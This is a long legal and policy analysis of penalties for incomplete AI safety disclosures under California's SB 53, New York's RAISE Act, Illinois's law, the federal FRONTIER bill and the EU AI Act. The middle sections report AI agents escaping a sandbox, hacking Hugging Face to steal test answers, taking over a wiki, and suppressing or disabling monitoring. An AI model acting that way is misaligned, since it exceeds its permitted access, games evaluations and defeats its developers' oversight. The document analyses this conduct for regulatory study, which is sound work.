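Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking a specific promise but not for declining to make it. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but sets no minimum for any of them. ARI points out that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that has promised more can withdraw the promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

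Gallagher's main example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to add particular safeguards, or pause, if a model reached certain abilities. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the act took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the new framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the more detailed policy remained voluntary while the thinner one became enforceable under the act. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

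Anthropic's compliance framework is better evidence against SB 53 than the removal of the pause. The company's leaders attributed the removal mostly to competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while rivals raced ahead, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, described heavy pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would trigger it. Those pressures would exist without any statute. Anthropic's decision to write a second, weaker document for the state is more plausibly a response to the act itself.

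OpenAI's experience gives other developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Its Frontier Governance Framework had a tier for every category and safeguards for every tier, so outsiders could see that the tiers were missing from its disclosures. A vaguer document would have given the Midas Project little to check.

Companies have also stretched safety rules that they wrote before any law bound them. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. On 12 February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new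 evaluations after a material gain in performance. The company first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the reasoning mode had been using the new model all along. If so, Google may have published a required report seven days late.

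Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the act's lack of detail. As Gallagher summarises the argument, the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards, so the people who build it should lead. Test awareness is a good example, because a statute that prescribed the evaluations of 2024 would have required developers to keep using tests that models increasingly recognise. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules but does not think companies should therefore write them. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version of this for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods.

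The need for flexibility is a reason to let developers change what their frameworks contain, but it does not require letting them weaken those frameworks on their own authority. SB 53 could let companies revise their tests as often as they like and still require some commitment in each category, or public notice before a company drops a commitment.

The act has one check on the two-document approach, because its ban on misleading statements covers a developer's management of catastrophic risk in general, not only its official framework. If a company told the public that it followed its voluntary policy and secretly did not, it could be liable for the statement even though the policy itself was not binding. The good-faith exception would apply to such statements, and a cautious company could say less about its voluntary policy. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments in the system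 card, but it would not have to discuss them in interviews or blog posts.

### What the Attorney General has done

As of 5 December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced no case under SB 53. His office may be investigating confidentially. When the Midas Project made its first complaint, the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing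 and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

The suit relies on laws that are older and more general than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names two grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes that law as a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53.

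The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Breaking into a company's servers met none of those requirements. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the act, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

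One category of incident, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour that OpenAI disclosed later may come closer to this than the hack did. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show deception and increased risk, and OpenAI would owe a fine only if it had failed to report the incident to the state in time.

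The Attorney General also had practical reasons to prefer the older law. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, whereas he wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the state wants monitoring systems, secure test environments and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as high. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents, which would bring only $200,000 at one violation each. But California courts have often counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement, and OpenAI has very many users in the state. The Unfair Competition Law also requires no proof of intent to deceive and has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53.

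Much of the complaint still concerns disclosure. According to CBS News, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that its subpoenas produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents it knew about.

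California should already have some of this information without a subpoena, because SB 53 normally requires OpenAI to send the state's emergency-services office a summary of the risks of using its models internally every three months. If a summary sent before July described the test environment as secure when staff had reason to doubt it, the Attorney General could seek a fine for a misleading statement. The summaries are confidential, so the Midas Project cannot check them as it checked the system cards.

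## New York, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER bill

Legislators in New York and Illinois modelled their laws on SB 53 and kept its rule that a fine does not grow while a gap in a disclosure stays open. They changed how the state might find the gap and how much a repeat offender pays. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let fines grow every day but make false statements harder to punish.

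### New York: higher fines for repeat violations

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General can fine a large frontier developer on the same four grounds as in California, and the good-faith exception again covers only misleading statements. Fines depend on severity, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

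The act does not define a repeat violation. If OpenAI had released its three models without risk tiers under this law, and a court treated each release as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $7 million with the second and third releases counted as repeats. If a violation counts as a repeat only after a court has penalized an earlier one, the maximum would be $3 million, the same as in California.

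New York also requires a developer's frontier AI framework to describe in detail how the developer "handles" each subject, while California lets the developer describe how it "approaches" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including rules that add to what developers must report or publish. It could therefore define what a complete report contains without new legislation, which would make it easier to prove that a report is incomplete.

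Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company that already has the facts cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They file their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is due by 1 January. The office needs only a hearing to charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. This daily charge covers registration errors such as a wrong address, but not omitted safety information such as a missing pathogen result. Registration resembles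 the permit that Cruise lost, but a developer does not lose its registration for leaving information out of its system cards.

On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the act. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI, and the office was still hiring lawyers for it in late November, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September James had asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). New York requires no audits, so employees are probably its best source on results that a developer left out. Under the act, the financial regulator must also consider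 sending the Attorney General incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal use.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of procedure

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 7 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and it passed the state House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Its maximum fines are the same as New York's, and only the state Attorney General can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

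The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on site or without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

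An auditor with that access could find a result that the developer left out of its system card, or a promised test that it never ran. In a case like OpenAI's missing tiers, the auditor could also learn whether staff had assigned the tiers internally, which outsiders could not tell. But METR describes the audit as procedural, because nothing in the law tells the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. If the developer promises a pathogen test in its framework and runs a poor one, an auditor could still find full compliance.

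That reading may be slightly too narrow. The audit covers every requirement of the section it appears in, including the ban on materially misleading statements. An auditor who found that a developer had called a crude test thorough would arguably have to report it.

Developers have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor because they choose and pay the auditor, and a report of a serious deviation gives the Attorney General much of the evidence for a fine. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest in their own bill. In the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. The standard for a procedural audit is mostly the developer's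 own framework, so an auditor will find fewer deviations if that framework is vague.

The Attorney General gets only the redacted report, even on request. An omission could also go unnoticed for a year before the next audit, and the maximum fine would not rise in the meantime. As in New York, the only daily penalty is for registration violations. METR notes that developers owe $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or submitting false information in one.

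### The FRONTIER bill: daily fines and a test of knowledge

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and write rules. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and could ask a court to order compliance.

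The bill defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. That would include a heavily funded start-up that the state laws treat as small. Most of the fines would apply to frontier developers of any size.

The bill is much more lenient on false statements than the state laws are. A developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, about a subject that its transparency report has to cover. The bill's good-faith exception seems almost redundant, since a company could rarely make a statement in good faith while knowing it was false. Unlike the state laws, the ban covers only the transparency report and not interviews, blog posts or the framework. It is broader in one respect, because the false statement does not have to be material.

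The word "knowingly" does not apply to the duty to include required information. A transparency report must cover each catastrophic-risk assessment conducted under the framework, along with its results. A developer that forgets one breaks the law, even if it acted unknowingly and in good faith.

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as in Illinois, to check whether they followed their frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an outside verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This review would cover weak safety tests, which an auditor checking only compliance can miss.

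The verifier would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that a previous finding no longer holds, or that a developer's earlier response to an assessment has become inaccurate or misleading. SB 53 does not require such corrections. A developer that makes a material misrepresentation or omission in its response would face the $1 million daily fine even without proof that it acted knowingly, so the bill would hold it to a stricter standard in a filing to the regulator than in its public system card.

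A verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards would lose its licence, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, even though developers hire them. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

### A 90-day omission under each text

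Suppose a large developer releases a model in March 2028, when all three texts could apply. Its framework requires a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Staff run the test but accidentally leave the result out of the system card, and the developer adds it 90 days later. The developer has no earlier violations. The first row of the table gives the maximum fine in this case, and the other rows give it under different facts.

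| What went wrong for 90 days | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required result was missing by accident | $1 million | $1 million | $90 million |
| A result was materially wrong through carelessness | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| A result was materially wrong and staff knew it | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million to $90 million |
| The registration named the wrong owner | $90,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |

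Each figure counts the mistake as one violation, apart from the daily counting. The state fines for the missing result, including California's, could total $3 million.

The third row has a range because a developer arguably *makes* a statement only once, on the day it publishes the card. If a court took that view, the maximum penalty for a deliberate lie would be $1 million, and an honest omission could carry 90 times that. Prosecutors would argue that a false report remains false every day it stays online. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding a duty to correct the report, with the daily fine running from the day the developer learns of the error.

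Daily accrual encourages a developer to fix a gap quickly once someone else has noticed it, but it can discourage disclosure when only the developer knows. A company that finds an omission from 18 months ago would face a maximum penalty of about $540 million if it disclosed it, and the federal bill has no safe harbour. Courts would probably impose far less, but the bill does not tell them how to set the amount and, unlike the state laws, does not mention severity.

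### The Hugging Face breach and reports that nobody had to file

An incident can reveal that an earlier disclosure was incomplete, because it shows how a model and its safeguards behaved outside the tests. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, shows that the state laws may do little to expose incomplete disclosures in this way.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents exploited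 a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

Only California's law was in force at the time, but New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Only the category for deceptive models could apply to the breach, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its three elements uncertain:

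- **Deception:** the agents cheated on the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means without trying to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour:** OpenAI was testing for hacking skill inside a sandbox, and apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company. This element is arguably met.
- **Materially greater catastrophic risk:** nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which makes this the hardest element to satisfy.

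They also object that the law requires a conclusion that a model deceived someone before it provides for a report, although a regulator often needs the report to reach that conclusion.

Even a mandatory report would have contained little. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and New York's law also requires it to say whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want to know whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, whether it had properly secured the test environment and how long it took to notice the escape. Those answers would show whether an earlier disclosure, such as a quarterly summary of internal risks, had a gap that staff knew about. If nobody had seen any warning, the error in the summary was probably excusable.

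New York and Illinois require developers to send quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that made no assessment seems to have nothing to send unless its framework promised one. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this sort reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less carefully.

The FRONTIER bill would handle such an incident better. It drops the injury requirement for stolen model weights and for loss of control, though it does not define loss of control. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as a reason for the bill. After an incident, the Under Secretary could require more details by regulation and order a new assessment of a very large developer to check earlier findings.

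But the bill would do little to protect employees who know about a gap. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on an online forum, notes that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but does not protect workers from being fired for doing so. An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, included that protection. METR notes that Illinois, by contrast, bars retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation and does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so the protection may extend to workers who go to the press.

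### One national rule or a federal minimum

As introduced, the FRONTIER bill would preempt some state laws by barring states from adopting or enforcing any that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the forum essay, the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. The bill would not displace generally applicable laws, so California could probably still sue OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law.

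Schruers argues that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. It also covers all state AI laws, of which legislators enacted 131 in 2025, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of three laws that bind a handful of developers. Schruers's example of contradictory rules came from online age verification, and his worry about small businesses hardly applies to companies that train frontier models.

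The three state laws mostly agree. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. The stronger argument for a single rule is that three attorneys general could each seek a fine for the same sentence in a system card, and their courts could disagree about whether it was misleading.

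Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Trahan moved in that direction on 19 November, when she published an outline that replaces the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective.

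The 90-day example shows why that would be difficult if the rewrite kept the original penalties. New York could fine a careless misstatement that federal law would excuse, but the federal fine for an accidental omission could be 90 times as large. A court comparing the laws provision by provision might keep New York's rule on false statements and apply the federal rule on missing results, but if it compared each law as a whole, it would have no obvious way to choose.

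The original bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who spoke on the same panel, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

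## European fines for incomplete information

In the European Union, the maximum fine for an incomplete disclosure rises with the size of the company. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose fines without first suing. Its AI Office supervises providers of *general-purpose AI models*, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks. These companies have had to follow the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

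The Commission had announced no fine for a model provider by early December 2026. But it has fined three companies for giving it wrong or misleading information about mergers, under a law with very similar wording.

### The fine for model providers

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
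- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

To fine a provider on any ground, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. SB 53 has no such requirement for a missing document. In Europe, a developer whose employee accidentally left out a result could argue that it had taken reasonable care. This argument would often fail, because the developer could easily have compared the results in its files with the list of what its report must contain. The argument is stronger for a developer that tested competently but got misleading results because the model recognised the test.

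The Commission probably does not have to show that the person who wrote the document knew about the gap. In competition cases the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a company can be at fault even if its managers did not know about the infringement, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) it took the same view of fines under data protection law. Those rulings concern other statutes, but Article 101 uses the same test of intent or negligence. A company in Cruise's position would therefore get little protection from showing that the paralegal who drafted its report did not know what was missing.

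The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine. A gap that lasts a year can therefore lead to a larger fine than one that lasts a week, but the maximum does not rise each day as it would under the FRONTIER bill.

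It is unclear whether Article 101 allows fines for bad information in a report that a provider sends on its own initiative. The ground for fining bad information appears in the same clause as the duty to answer requests, so a court could read it as covering only answers to requests. Article 99, which covers AI systems, penalises bad information "in reply to a request". Article 101 does not contain that limit, which suggests that it also covers voluntary reports. A court that reads penalties narrowly might still exclude them, and none has ruled on the question.

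### The lower tier for AI systems

The Act distinguishes between a model and an *AI system*, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot built on a language model. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current Article 99, which sets a lower maximum fine for bad information about systems.

| | Model (Article 101) | AI system (Article 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher |
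| Intent or negligence | The Commission must find one of them | One factor in whether to fine and how much |
| Information covered | Unsettled | Replies to requests |
| Reporting one's own infringement | Not among the listed factors | A listed factor |

Under Article 99, smaller companies face the lower of the two maximum fines. The difference in fault requirements makes the offence with the lower fine easier to prove, since an authority can fine a system provider for an honest mistake and take the honesty into account when setting the amount. The authority must also consider whether the company reported the problem itself. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting, although the Commission could consider it under gravity or proportionality. The firms with the most dangerous models therefore have less assurance that reporting a problem themselves will reduce their fine.

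National authorities normally enforce Article 99, but in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on EUR-Lex, gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The same officials can now question a company about both its model and the chatbot it built on that model, and the fine for a bad answer about the model can be three times as high as for one about the chatbot.

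For systems, the Omnibus also distinguishes two kinds of request. A company may decline a *simple request*, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, it must also warn the company about fines for incomplete answers. A company therefore runs less risk of a fine when it leaves something out of a voluntary reply, unless the omission makes the rest misleading. However, the article on fines makes this distinction less clear, because it lists incomplete information as grounds for a fine after either kind of request.

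### From the model report to a fine

Suppose a developer's staff find that a new model gives meaningful help with making a pathogen, and the company omits this finding from the information it sends to EU regulators.

The first document is the *model report*, which developers that have signed the Code of Practice must send to the AI Office before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. According to METR, the report must describe the model, its capabilities, the safeguards and the role of outside evaluators, and explain how the company identified and analysed the risks and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company uploads it to EU SEND, a secure platform. A summary becomes public only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

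The AI Office receives the report but does not approve the model. The developer can release it without waiting for an answer.

Omitting a result from a model report would not automatically lead to a fine, because the Code is voluntary and breaking it is not one of the four grounds for one. The Commission would have to link the omission to a breach of the Act itself. It could cite Article 53, which requires a provider to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the AI Office. It could also cite Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the result is in the technical file and missing only from the model report, the case would depend heavily on the disputed wording about incomplete information.

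A formal request removes most of that doubt. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials demand the technical documentation and anything else they need to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, the information required and the possible fines. The company remains responsible for anything its outside lawyers leave out of the answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" before sending a request, and the European Commission calls informal technical talks its "first tool of choice".

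Requests for information depend on officials knowing what to ask. The Commission would judge whether an answer is complete by comparing it with the question, so a developer asked only about cybersecurity tests could leave out the pathogen result and still answer fully. California's utilities commission penalised Cruise for failing to volunteer a fact before the deadline for its answer. Article 91 does not require developers to volunteer information in this way, though the Code requires its signatories to update their model reports.

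If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 (ai-act-law.eu) also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging that would show what they are testing. Outside experts may do the testing, and the Commission checks whether they have had contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

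An evaluation could find the pathogen capability even if nobody at the company had written it down. It could also show that the company's test was too weak to detect the danger, while an auditor checking procedure in Illinois might pass the same test. The Commission would still need to show negligence, so it would matter whether the company's method was reasonable when it ran the test.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The reply must itself be correct, complete and not misleading. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with redactions, and specified outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete information. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase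 a fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from its end. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The duty to comply already applied in March 2026, but the power to fine did not begin until 2 August. A company that sent an incomplete report in March could therefore argue that the Commission cannot punish it for the period before that date. The Commission could reply that the documentation was still incomplete after 2 August. It could also request the missing result and penalise an inadequate answer, which would be a new infringement.

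### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the week of Monday 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). On 26 August a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, three days after the spokesman said companies had received them. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

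The Commission has not named the recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described these as only requests for information and said that dialogue with all the companies was continuing. He would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) relays a plausible but unconfirmed report that the security requests went to those two companies and Google DeepMind.

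One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Wright describes questions about how the companies test for cybersecurity risks, what stops a model from taking unauthorised actions, and how staff respond when a model escapes a test environment. The other set went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this second set alone, but the Commission used that figure for both sets together, so very few companies may have had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities.

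The timing suggests that the AI Office was responding to that summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Answers to the security questions could also reveal earlier omissions. If a model report sent in the spring described a test environment as isolated, an accurate account of how the models escaped from it in July might contradict the report.

Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious property damage was hard to identify. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report. That date would matter if the Act did require a report, because providers must report "without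 undue delay" and Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before they spoke publicly. The Commission was examining the filing and had announced no enforcement step.

OpenAI had some reason to file even if it was unsure. The Code of Practice, which it signed in 2025, states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories must also consider near misses, which the Act does not mention, when deciding whether to update a model report. These provisions make it easier to report a doubtful case, but they do not promise a lower fine if the report reveals an earlier omission.

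The AI Office has limited staff to follow up all this material. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can get help from the scientific panel, the EU's cybersecurity agency and businesses that build products on a model, which have the right to complain when the model's provider breaks the rules.

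### Three fines for misleading merger filings

Before a large merger, the companies must describe their businesses and plans to the Commission, which relies heavily on this information to decide whether the deal would harm competition. Under the EU's Merger Regulation of 2004, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information. The previous maximum was €50,000. The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, the same three factors as in Article 101.

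**Facebook** bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for an announced price of $19 billion. It told the Commission, in its notification and again when officials asked, that it could not reliably match Facebook accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that allowed the accounts to be linked. The Commission found that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. Facebook said its errors were unintentional, but the Commission concluded that the company had been at least negligent, which was enough for a fine.

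In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, half for the notification and half for the later answer. It considered both infringements serious but gave Facebook credit for admitting them and waiving some of its procedural rights. The Commission imposed the fine even though the false statement had not changed the outcome of the merger review. The approval stood because it rested on several other considerations, and officials had also assessed in 2014 what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts.

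**General Electric** notified the Commission in January 2017 that it planned to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. GE said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from a third party that GE was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. GE withdrew the filing on 2 February and submitted a corrected one on 13 February. The Commission approved the deal in March.

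The Commission fined GE €52 million in April 2019 after finding that it had been at least negligent. It considered the infringement serious because it needed information about GE's future products to assess competition, both in this deal and in Siemens's purchase of Gamesa, a rival turbine maker. GE had promptly corrected its filing, and the merger approval stood because officials had based it on the corrected version.

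**Sigma-Aldrich**, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals, agreed to a takeover by the German company Merck. The Commission approved it in June 2015 on condition that the companies sold part of Sigma-Aldrich's business, which Honeywell bought. Sigma-Aldrich had not disclosed iCap, an innovation project closely linked to that business, so the project was left out of the package to be sold. The Commission found three infringements, two in answers to its questions and one in the final description of the package. It concluded that Sigma-Aldrich had withheld the information to avoid handing the project to the buyer.

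In May 2021 the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million, the smallest of the three fines, for what looks like the most deliberate conduct. The approval again stood. The undisclosed project affected how competitive Honeywell's new business would be, but the reason for approving the deal on condition of a sale still held. The Merger Regulation allows the Commission to revoke an approval based on incorrect information from one of the companies, but the Commission did not do so in any of these cases.

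These cases show that the Commission will fine a company for misleading information even when the information did not change its decision, so a developer would gain little by arguing that the AI Office would have allowed the release anyway. The process is also slow. The Commission fined Facebook and GE more than two years after their misleading statements, and Sigma-Aldrich almost six years after. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a similarly delayed fine would concern a model that its developer had replaced several times.

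Regulators caught both companies partly by luck. Facebook exposed its own misstatement by launching the feature, and GE had told its customers what it left out of its filing. A language model's dangerous abilities may also become obvious once people use it, but proving that staff already knew about them would be harder.

### What signing the Code changes

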